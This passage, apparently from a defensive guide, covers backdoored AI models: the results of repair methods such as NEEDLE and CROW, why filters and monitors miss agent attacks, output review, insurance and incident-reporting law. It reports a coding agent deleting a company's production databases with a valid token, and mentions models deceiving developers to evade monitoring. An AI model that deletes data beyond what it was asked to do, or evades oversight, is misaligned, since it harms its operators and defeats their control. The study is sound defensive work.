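| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered questions | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning on triggered questions cut the insults and refusals to 1% or less, but the code attacks still worked 84% to 92% of the time, a difference the averages obscure. The training examples were general questions, which may explain why the repair didn't carry over to programming. Kim and colleagues used programming examples when they prepared NEEDLE for those attacks, so the comparison somewhat favors their method. Anyone repairing a coding agent this way should include coding tasks in the training and test the result on different coding tasks.

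NEEDLE edits the weights directly. It first finds a direction, *b*, associated with the backdoor, much as a linear probe does. Simply stopping each layer from adding anything in that direction can make the model less safe. When Kim and colleagues did this to remove one backdoor from Gemma, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points, because *b* overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests.

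NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions, *R*, and calculates *u*, the part of *b* that lies outside them. It then changes each table of weights, *W*, as follows:

*u* = *b* − *RR*ᵀ*b*

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

The new table adds nothing along *b* and contributes the same amount as before along the refusal directions. Edits to one layer still affect the next, so the method works through the layers in order and makes small corrections. In the same test, harmful answers rose by 5.8 points instead of 14. NEEDLE stopped all the code attacks but left one refusal backdoor in Qwen working 15.5% of the time, probably because the behavior the attacker planted was itself a refusal.

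A repair can also do more harm than the table shows. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but the model lost 14.8% of its measured ability and gave harmful answers 19.8 percentage points more often. A hospital that checked only whether the trigger still worked would have missed both problems and approved the repaired model.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Some researchers try to remove unknown backdoors by removing known ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave models of up to 8 billion parameters eight backdoors each, then trained them to ignore one trigger at a time. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no effect. A repair was more likely to remove a second backdoor the more closely its internal changes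 resembled those needed to remove that backdoor directly.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a repair in which the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too.

This is promising, but the results don't support relying on it yet. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers that Bouger and colleagues planted were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore only strings of that type. An attacker could instead use an ordinary phrase or a situation as the trigger.

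Antipov's November news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026) describes three more methods. The first, which cleans adapters, cut attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10%. The second makes the model store any backdoor in a separate component during training, and the developer then switches that component off. This method can't help with a model that is already trained. The third needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy, and its description matches BD-VAX. In Kim and colleagues' tests, BD-VAX left more than a quarter of attacks working on average, which is a reason for caution.

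*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair for adapters that takes less than 20 seconds to prepare and doesn't change the base model. If the hospital's supplier still has the original adapter, it can load that instead.

Running even a quick repair on every model as a precaution can reduce the performance of models that have no backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested eight repair methods on image classifiers trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Seven methods reduced accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points on average, and the eighth usually ruined the model. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its own method preserves the performance of clean language models, so the loss of performance depends on the method. An operator should measure this loss on a clean model of the same type before repairing a suspect one.

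### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter is meant to stop a backdoor from doing harm without removing it. If investigators know the trigger, they can block it within hours, but earlier tests showed that inexact versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. Boisvert and colleagues tried two general-purpose filters that inspected what their agents read and did. In the online shop, the attack still succeeded every time. In web browsing, it succeeded 85% of the time with one filter and 93% with the other, compared with 92% without either. A single action, such as sending data to a server, can look normal unless the filter also checks it against the user's request.

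*CleanGen* (2024) describes a different kind of filter for language models. It finds tokens to which the suspect model assigns a suspiciously high probability and replaces them with tokens from a second model. This works only if the second model doesn't have the same backdoor, and the operator has to run both models.

Limiting an agent's permissions is usually more reliable than trying to recognize every attack. An agent that can't connect to outside servers can't send data to an attacker's server, no matter what triggers the attempt. Limiting permissions would achieve little for the hospital's scan reader, because the harm comes from a wrong answer. A radiologist would have to check every scan instead.

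### What the model has already produced

Replacing the model doesn't correct the outputs it has already produced. Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to ask which other systems relied on those outputs. Investigators can use the deployment history and output logs to list what the model produced during the exposure period. If these records don't show which version produced each output, every output from that period is suspect.

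For a coding agent, the list should include every change it wrote or suggested. Engineers can begin with code that handles passwords, payments or outside data, and search for the flaw that exposed the attack. Finding that flaw doesn't mean the rest of the code is safe, because the agent may have introduced others. Engineers should also rebuild and redistribute any software that contained bad code, since correcting the source code alone leaves customers with the old version.

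The hospital can run a known-good version of the model on the old scans and have radiologists start with the scans on which the two versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 180 of 6,000 scans. Radiologists would read those, then a random sample of the other 5,820. If they found no missed tumors in a sample of 300, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 5,820 scans contain one. That could still mean as many as 58 patients, so the hospital might decide to have all the scans read, and the cost of doing so is part of the loss.

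The altered model's outputs can also carry the problem into other models, as happened between agents in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. A developer should remove those outputs from every training set and treat any model already trained on them as a derivative of the altered model. If the trigger never appeared while the altered model was producing those outputs, the new model may not have learned the backdoor, but the developer should still test for it.

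### Evidence for returning a model to service

The evidence required depends on what happened and how the owner repaired it.

| Situation | Evidence that would justify a return |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the stored weights or swapped an adapter | Every restored file matches a hash saved before the attacker could have had access |
| Someone flipped bits in memory | A newly loaded copy matches the trusted file, and no untrusted program shares the hardware |
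| Fine-tuning data from a known source was poisoned | The developer has retrained from a trusted base model without that source, and the trigger no longer works |
| The trigger is known, but nobody can retrain the model | The trigger and variants of it fail across many tasks, including the one the attacker targeted, and the model's permissions remain limited |
| Investigators suspect poisoning but have found neither trigger nor source | No available test is enough. The owner should use a model with a different history or have a person check every output |

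The owner must always close the route the attacker used. Testers should also compare the repaired model's failures with a clean model's, since a bad answer alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived.

A low attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. A rate of 2% might be acceptable for a chatbot that can only recommend films, but not for an agent that can transfer money. For its scan-reading model, the hospital should insist on a trusted earlier version or a retrained model, because a model with its backdoor trained out could still miss tumors in circumstances nobody tested.

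The owner also has to repeat its ordinary accuracy and safety tests. CoSAI recommends returning the system to service in stages, with management approval at key points and extra monitoring. The hospital could first run the restored model alongside its radiologists, without showing them the model's answers, and compare those answers with theirs. This would reveal ordinary mistakes, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appeared.

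Monitoring has to produce few enough alerts for staff to investigate. When Boisvert and colleagues tested *Watch the Weights*, the monitor described earlier, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to the examples used to teach the monitor what was normal. The hospital should therefore calibrate any monitor on its own scans. Before the model returns to use, the hospital should also decide how many missed tumors or unexplained changes would make it withdraw the model again, and who would give the order.

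## Counting the loss and finding out which insurance answers

While engineers restore or replace an altered model, someone has to work out the total cost of the event. The owner needs the figure for its accounts, for any claim against the attacker or a supplier, and for its insurer. Most of the evidence comes from invoices, time sheets and what the investigators have already collected, so staff should start recording their hours as soon as they suspect tampering.

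### The parts of the loss

| Part | What it includes | Evidence for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Outside experts, lawyers, staff time and the computing used for tests | Invoices, time sheets and cloud bills |
| Restoration | Reloading a trusted copy, retraining or editing the model, then repeating its safety tests | Job records showing which chips ran, for how long and at what price |
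| Interruption | Income lost while the model is out of service, or the extra cost of doing its work by hand | Normal income and costs, with the dates of withdrawal and return |
| Review of past outputs | Finding, checking and correcting what the altered model produced | Deployment history and output logs |
| Liability | Compensation for people and companies that the outputs harmed, and the cost of defending claims | Proof that the alteration, and not an ordinary error, caused each bad output |
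| Lost value of the model | Improvements the owner can't recover and customers who don't come back | Sales and test results from before and after |

Regulators may add penalties, depending on the rules that apply.

Much of the cost of a data breach depends on the number of records exposed, because the company has to identify and notify the people in those records and may have to compensate them. Twice as many records mean roughly twice as many letters and phone calls. An insurer can estimate the cost in advance by asking how many records a customer holds.

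Counting exposed records does little to measure the loss from an integrity compromise, which may expose none. The cost depends on how many outputs the model produced during the exposure period, how many of them someone has to check, and what people did because of them. A company with only a few thousand customers could have a model that makes millions of decisions a year.

Lost value, the last part of the table, can overlap with restoration. If an owner spends $400,000 on retraining and the new model is as good as the old one, the owner shouldn't count the same loss again as lost value. Lost value covers only losses the repair doesn't recover, such as several months of improvements lost by going back to an earlier version.

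### A lender with and without logs

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model makes 2,000 decisions a day, and the lender finds that an altered version has been running for 120 days and has made 240,000 decisions. The alteration is a backdoor triggered by one employer's name, so it affected only 0.5% of those decisions, or 1,200. Having a loan officer review a decision costs $15.

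If the lender's logs contain each application and the model version that processed it, staff who know the trigger can pick out the 1,200 decisions and review them for $18,000. Without logs, staff can't tell which of the 240,000 decisions those are, and reviewing all 240,000 costs $3.6 million. The attack and the harm to applicants are the same in both cases, but the missing logs make the review 200 times as expensive.

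Partial records give figures in between, or worse ones.

| What the records show | Decisions to review | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The application and model version behind every decision | 1,200 | $18,000 |
| Only that the altered model ran on one of ten equally busy servers, and which decisions that server made | 24,000 | $360,000 |
| Only the dates on which the altered model started and stopped running | 240,000 | $3.6 million |
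| Not even the start date, so the lender checks a full year | 730,000 | $10.95 million |

The cost in each row is the number of decisions per day, times the number of days, times the share of decisions that staff must review, times the cost of one review. Each extra day of exposure adds $30,000 if staff must review every decision, and $150 if they can isolate the affected ones.

A lender without logs might have a cheaper option. If its loan files contain exactly what the model received, it can rerun the applications on a known-good version of the model and review only the decisions that differ, as the hospital could with its old scans. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 decisions would cost $15,000 and would almost certainly include an affected one, but the lender would still have to find nearly 1,200 other affected applicants.

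Wrong decisions can cause losses beyond the cost of reviewing them. Suppose all 1,200 were approvals of $10,000 loans, and the reviewers conclude that a sound model would have approved 900 of them. The compromise caused only the other 300 approvals. If 60 of those borrowers default and repay nothing, the lender loses $600,000, many times what a well-documented review cost. The lender shouldn't count defaults among the 900, because it would have made those loans with an intact model. If the backdoor had made the model refuse loans instead, the applicants would have suffered the main loss, and the lender would face their claims.

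Interruption adds to the total loss. If loan officers make decisions in place of the model for ten days at the same $15 each, the lender pays $300,000.

### ByteDance: three very different figures

ByteDance's dispute with the intern it accused of sabotage is one of the few real cases with published figures. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that the intern had interfered with a cluster of 8,000 graphics processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The company said the intern's actions had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models.

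The following month, the company's lawsuit became public. The company was seeking 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which reporters Mo and Goh described as an unusually large sum to demand from an intern. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses. Legal experts thought the 8 million yuan was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

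凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, says that the court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, about $69,000 at the 2024 exchange rate and one-sixteenth of the amount claimed. The court rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim in tort, the law of wrongful harm, and refused to order an apology. ByteDance has appealed, so the figure may change.

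Accounts of the award also differ. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story, based on a copy of the ruling, that the court ordered the 500,000 yuan payment and the forfeiture of all the intern's wages. The intern said in a podcast that the 500,000 yuan equaled three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs. It is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to the 500,000 yuan.

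The two sides disagree about how long the interference lasted, and any estimate of the loss depends on that. The intern admits to stopping or stalling a colleague's programs about five times over roughly ten days. According to 凤凰网科技, a document compiled by people involved in the affected work says the interference disrupted two projects for four months. These were a research project that used no more than 100 processors and Goku, a video generation model in which ByteDance was investing heavily. TechNode's account of the company's allegation mentions only June and July.

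If the document is right, much of the loss was staff time. From May to July, the Goku team kept checking logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce faults on other machines, because an intermittent fault could have come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. On July 30, a team member noticed changes in the software that feeds data to the model during training. According to login records for the machine with that software, only one person other than its owner had logged in. ByteDance could estimate the cost of those months from time sheets and processor records, but it would have to separate the faults caused by sabotage from those that occur in any large training project.

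None of the three figures reliably measures the cost of an integrity compromise. The first was a rumor, the second was a claimant's demand, and the third was an award for breach of contract. The news reports don't give the court's reasons for rejecting the larger claim, so they don't show that the cost of wasted computing is impossible to recover. ByteDance also said its finished models were unaffected. If so, it didn't have to review past outputs or compensate customers, which can be the most expensive parts of such a loss.

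The case also shows how an attacked company's interests can conflict. It wants to reassure the public that the damage was small but show a court or insurer that it was large, and the insurer's lawyers will also read its press statement.

### What has to happen before an insurer pays

Companies usually hold several policies, which insurers designed for different kinds of loss:

- Cyber insurance pays a company's own costs after an attack on its computers, and often some claims by other people.
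- Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, pays when a customer claims that a technology product or service failed.
- General liability insurance pays mainly for injuries to people and damage to property.
- Directors and officers insurance, or D&O, pays for claims against a company's leaders.

Which policy applies depends on who is claiming and for what. If the hospital's scan reader misses tumors because someone tampered with it, the hospital might claim on its cyber policy for the cost of restoring the model and on its malpractice insurance for claims by patients. The supplier might need technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance for the hospital's claim against it. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an article by the US law firm Fenwick, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, but warns that they weren't designed for liability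 arising from a model's output.

Some policies name the risk, which is called affirmative cover. Under silent cover, the policy neither names nor excludes the risk, and the parties may not find out whether they have cover until there is a claim. The outcome then depends largely on the trigger, the event that has to happen before the insurer pays.

Insurers often write cyber policies on the assumption that there is an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. The agent used a valid access token and there was no attacker, so there may have been no insured event. Nobody had altered the model, so this wasn't an integrity compromise, but some integrity compromises raise the same coverage problem. The table applies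 a strict trigger, unauthorized access to the policyholder's own computers, to different kinds of tampering, though actual policy wording varies.

| What happened | How well it fits the trigger |
|---|---|
| An outsider used a stolen login to fine-tune the model | Well, if the logs show that the employee didn't make the login |
| An employee with a valid login altered the weights | Uncertain, because the employee had authority to enter but not to make the change |
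| Someone poisoned a public web page that the developer collected | Badly, because nobody entered the developer's systems |
| The policyholder downloaded a model that already had a backdoor | Badly, because the policyholder brought it in |
| Someone altered a model that the policyholder rents | Badly, unless the policy extends to attacks on suppliers |
| Another user of a shared machine flipped bits in memory | Uncertain, because that user had a right to run programs there |

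A policyholder usually has to prove that its loss falls within the cover. If the cover depends on how someone gained access, an investigator who can show that the model was altered, but not how, may not have enough to support the claim. The policyholder could avoid this by negotiating a trigger based on the change itself, such as any unauthorized change to the model or to the data or process that made it.

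Interruption cover often pays only when a system stops working, and only after a waiting period of some hours. An altered model keeps working, so the interruption doesn't begin until the owner takes it out of service. The owner should check that the policy counts a precautionary shutdown as an interruption. If it doesn't, the owner has a financial reason to leave a dangerous model running.

### Retraining, dates and limits

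Many cyber policies pay to restore lost or corrupted data. A claim for reloading a trusted copy of the weights leaves little to dispute, but a claim for retraining the model is more likely to cause disagreement.

An insurer could argue that a retrained model is a new product, not restored data, or that it is better than the old one and the owner should pay for the improvement. It could also argue that the data the developer collected is unchanged, so nothing needs restoring. The owner could reply that weights are stored numbers like any other data, that these are corrupt, and that retraining is the only way to recreate them. The outcome would depend on how the policy defines "data" and "restore". The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises policyholders to confirm that interruption cover extends to damage to AI systems and training data, including the cost of retraining corrupted models, which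 suggests that ordinary policy wording does not settle the question.

The advice omits the work of checking a model's past decisions, which was the largest item for the lender without logs. This work isn't clearly data restoration, since the lender's data may be intact, and it isn't notifying people whose records leaked, so a buyer should ask for coverage that names it.

Dates can also defeat a claim, because months may pass between an attack and its discovery. Suppose the lender's policies run for calendar years, and the events are as follows:

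1. In November 2025, an attacker poisons the training data.
2. On February 10, 2026, the lender starts using the altered model.
3. On June 10, 2026, the lender discovers the problem and withdraws the model.
4. In January 2027, a rejected applicant sues.

Cover for the lender's own costs often depends on when it discovered the event, which points to the 2026 policy. Liability cover often depends on when someone made the claim, which points to the 2027 policy, unless the lender had already reported the circumstances to its 2026 insurer and the policy allowed for that. Either policy may also exclude events that began before a retroactive date. If that date were January 1, 2026, the insurer could argue that the event began in November 2025, and the lender could answer that nothing happened to it until February. Saved checkpoints and dated copies of the training data could therefore determine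 who pays, as well as show how the backdoor got in.

The date of discovery may be hard to establish because investigators often begin with a suspicion and confirm it weeks later. An insurer may argue that the lender knew enough at the start and reported too late, so it is safer to report a suspected compromise immediately. Many policies also require the insurer's consent before the policyholder hires investigators, so a prompt call can protect the claim for their fees.

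Even a valid claim may be subject to a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million in cyber insurance that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. If that sublimit applied to the lender's $3.6 million review, the lender would have to pay at least $3.1 million itself. With good logs, the review would cost $18,000, which is well under the sublimit and possibly below the deductible.

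### Policies that name data poisoning

In October 2024, AXA XL (2024) announced an endorsement, or addition, to its CyberRiskConnect policy for businesses that develop their own generative AI. One of the three risks it names is data poisoning, which it describes as manipulating or contaminating the data used to develop a model, "not just the client's data". That phrase appears to include poisoned data from public websites and suppliers. The announcement mentions costly data cleanup and litigation as consequences. The other two risks are negligent failure to get permission to use material, and liability under the EU AI Act.

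AXA XL's product sheet *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect* calls data poisoning "a type of cyber-attack", which helps a policyholder whose insurer might otherwise object that nobody broke in. But the sheet states that it does not guarantee cover in any particular case, and refers readers to the policy.

The descriptions don't mention unauthorized edits to finished weights or unauthorized fine-tuning. They also concern companies building generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other material. The hospital rents a model that reads scans, and the lender's model only approves or refuses applications, so neither is an obvious candidate. A buyer would have to ask AXA XL whether the contract covers more than the announcement describes.

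*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the market. It compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions, making 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded, or without a public position, then discussed their disagreements.

| Position | Combinations | Share |
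|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| None, or too little public evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Data poisoning had eight affirmative positions, as did false statements by a model. Only two threats had more, with nine each. By this count, a company worried about poisoning has more options than it would for most other threats.

The count is based on what insurers say publicly rather than on their contracts. Leung and colleagues counted a position as affirmative if a product page named the threat, even though only the contract could confirm the cover. They call their totals an upper bound and say that requiring evidence from policies would leave substantially fewer affirmative positions. The eight are therefore a starting point for enquiries, and far fewer might pay a given claim.

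The list of threats also has no separate entry for weight tampering or unauthorized fine-tuning, though it includes a compromised foundation model (another name for a base model) and poisoning of the documents a model consults. An insurer might treat weight tampering or unauthorized fine-tuning as a compromised model or as an ordinary hack, but a policyholder can't infer that from a positive answer about data poisoning.

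One product in the survey, Munich Re's aiSure, has a different kind of trigger. Since 2018, it has backed the performance guarantees that companies selling models give their customers. That arrangement may suit sabotage, because a fall in performance can be measured even if nobody can explain it. It would suit a backdoor much less well, because the seller could meet its guarantee while the backdoor still worked.

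Insurers have little experience to base their prices on. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the affirmative products. A companion study they describe compared the same threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between how many products named a threat and how often it appeared in the incidents. Model drift, for example, had seven affirmative positions and no recorded incidents, while fraud using fake audio or video had only three positions despite being the most frequent recent threat. Reported incidents are a poor measure of hidden tampering, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat wide availability of cover as a sign that insurers understand the risk.

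### The exclusions of 2026

While some insurers were adding cover, others were removing it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it, so a policyholder has to check its own policy for form CG 40 47.

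The exclusion applies regardless of why the model caused harm. If someone tampers with a generative model that advises factory workers and it gives an instruction that injures one of them, the injury may be excluded just as if the model had made an ordinary mistake. Proving the attack wouldn't help the policyholder recover under this policy, though it might under a cyber policy.

The exclusion changes little for many integrity losses. General liability insurance wouldn't normally pay to investigate or retrain a model, and the lender's losses are financial, with no injury or property damage. A credit model or scan reader also may not count as generative AI. The exclusion most affects companies whose generative models guide machines or give advice that could hurt people who act on it.

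Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 threats as clearly within the ISO exclusion, but warned that insurers could read "arising out of" much more widely. They found that the insurer W. R. Berkley's broader exclusion for D&O and some other liability policies applied to 39 of the threats. Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions of this kind, which bar claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI. If an altered model led shareholders to sue the lender's directors, such an exclusion might leave the directors without cover.

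Insurers are narrowing their policies independently of one another, so a company can suffer a loss that none of its policies covers. Infosecurity Magazine suggests checking the company's worst AI scenario, such as a poisoned model, against every policy before renewal to see which would pay first. Fenwick suggests that some companies could fill the remaining gaps with a captive, an insurance company that they own. A captive can write a policy to fit the risk, but the company still pays for its own losses.

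The model's supplier might also pay for some of the loss. Leung and colleagues note that large AI providers already promise to protect customers against some copyright claims but won't accept open-ended liability for everything customers do with a model. A customer that wants its provider to pay for reviewing past decisions after a compromise will probably have to negotiate that before signing the contract.

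### Many claims from one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance per year of a $3.6 million loss. On average it pays ten claims a year, or $36 million. If the lenders use unrelated models, most years will be fairly close to that average, and a year with more than 20 claims should occur less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose they all use the same model, and any compromise of it affects all of them. The insurer's average payout is still $36 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $3.6 billion in the other. A company that has collected $36 million a year can't pay that.

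Guy Carpenter argued in a 2024 paper that an AI vendor is a single point of failure for every customer that uses its models, whether the failure is an outage, a compromise or both. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error. Some insurers now exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

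Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem in their survey, and found no public product that covers the combined loss. They also class data poisoning as an insurable threat, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. One reason they give is that such losses are often independent from one deployment to the next. That may be true if someone poisons one company's fine-tuning data, but not if the poison is in a base model that thousands of companies have adapted.

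Guy Carpenter's specialists later took a less alarming view. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports a 2025 talk in which they argued that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns insurance catastrophe modelers. They expected it to make existing attacks more frequent and more severe. CyberCube and Cyence, two catastrophe modeling companies they had consulted, agreed. In their view, companies didn't yet use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for one failure to cause an insurance catastrophe. The follow-up, Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification*, accepts that AI may create new single points of failure, but says that interruptions to companies' use of AI wouldn't necessarily produce a major accumulation of claims.

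Both positions can be right, because the later argument is mainly about interruption. CyberCube defines a single point of failure as an incident in a shared technology that may disrupt the operations of many companies. A backdoored credit model might disrupt nobody for 120 days. The large costs would come after the backdoor was discovered, when every lender that had used the model had to review its decisions at the same time. Low dependence on AI for revenue wouldn't reduce those costs. One of the speakers, Matthew Berninger, came close to this point when he compared downloading a model with a hidden backdoor to bringing it into your house.

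Losses may also be less correlated than in the invented example, because a narrow backdoor may harm only the companies whose data contains the trigger. Most users of the model would then have few bad decisions to correct, though they might still have to pay for a search to find that out. The 2025 judgment about how widely companies use AI will need regular revision.

Insurers could spread the largest losses among investors by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues say nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI. An outage or withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may not match what insured companies lose. Silent tampering would be harder to use as a trigger, because losses could build up for months before anyone could observe an event. In the meantime, an insurer can estimate its exposure by asking each customer which base model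 its systems are built on, and a bill of materials for each system would make the answers easier to check.

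## Deciding who must be told

A policyholder tells its insurer about a compromise because it wants the insurer to pay. But regulators, customers and the people a model has harmed may hear nothing unless a law requires someone to tell them. Legislators wrote most reporting laws with stolen data, physical injury or interrupted services in mind, and altering a model may involve none of these.

An invented case shows where the gaps are. A software company in Ohio, whose shares trade in New York, runs a model that scores job applications for employers in the United States and the European Union. An intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to fine-tune the model to give a low score to any application that names a particular trade union. The altered model runs for 60 days. Complete access logs show that the intruder never opened an applicant's file, and nobody is injured. On the morning of December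 1, 2026, the company confirms that the weights were changed without approval and that the union's name lowers the score.

### Laws about personal data

Every US state has a data breach law, which generally requires a company to notify residents when an unauthorized person acquires their personal information. That usually means a name together with something like a Social Security or bank account number. California's statute covers an acquisition that "compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of such information. Despite the word "integrity", it doesn't require notice when someone alters a model without acquiring personal information.

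Some states, including New York, also count unauthorized access as a breach. New York lets a company treat signs that someone viewed, used or altered the information as evidence of access. An intruder who changes weights stored beside applicants' files may therefore trigger the law without copying anything. The Ohio company can rule this out only because it has complete logs. New York and California give companies 30 days to notify the people affected.

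The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach more broadly, as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. An attacker who poisons a model by changing real applicants' records has caused a breach even if nothing leaks.

It is less clear whether changing the weights has the same effect. The company could argue that weights are not personal data, but this fails if the model has memorized details about real people. The EU's data protection authorities say that has to be judged case by case. The company could also argue that a false score is new data rather than an alteration of old data, but this fails if the model rescored applicants already on file, because it replaced correct scores with false ones.

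If this is a breach, the company must tell the employers without undue delay, since it handles the data on their behalf. Each employer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the applicants. Employers have to keep a record of every breach, including those they don't report.

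The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk is high. As of July 2026, the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, and governments had delayed a vote because they disagreed about its content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Employers should therefore still plan for 72 hours.

### Laws about the most powerful models

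California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, far more than a hiring model needs. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that found a backdoor in a model with millions of users would not have to report it under this provision until someone was hurt.

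The heading also fits some kinds of tampering better than others. If an intruder edits the weights, someone has clearly modified them without authority. But if an attacker poisons web pages used for training, the developer's own approved training job changes the weights, and the developer could argue that nobody modified them without authority.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) covers the other three headings, two of which also require actual harm. The last applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model with the secret loyalties that worry Banerjee and Aarne might qualify, but an ordinary backdoor that waits for its trigger probably would not.

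A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can amend the report later. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Neither law takes effect until the beginning of 2027.

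New York's 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), written before the final amendments, says that the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days begin at discovery. A developer that took six weeks to make that determination could miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

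New York's report is also short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public, including employees and customers who know about tampering, will also be able to report incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so people harmed by an unreported incident can't sue under it.

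### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most relevant rules for the hiring model, but most of them don't apply yet. The Act classifies systems that analyze job applications as high-risk, along with those that assess loans or grade exams. Its duties for such systems include the following:

- Article 15 requires protection against attackers who poison training data or tamper with a pre-trained model. It requires security measures, not reports.
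- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, and the deployer, meaning the organization that uses it, to keep those logs for at least six months.
- Article 26 also requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident to tell the provider and the authorities.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all of these. They will apply to hiring and lending systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The later date applies to the hospital's scan reader if EU law treats it as a medical device, although medical device law has its own reporting rules.

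Six months of logs may also be too few if an attack takes nine months to discover, as in the scenario Banerjee and Aarne imagine.

Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. The regulation also exempts most systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The Ohio company therefore probably has no duty under Article 73 in December 2026, though a regulator might disagree.

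If the same backdoor turned up in a hiring system launched in 2028, the company would probably have to report it. Serious incidents include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is injured, and rejecting people for belonging to a union would probably qualify. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as a similar example. A backdoor that favored applicants who used a secret phrase would be a harder case, because it would be unfair to the other applicants but wouldn't necessarily infringe a fundamental right.

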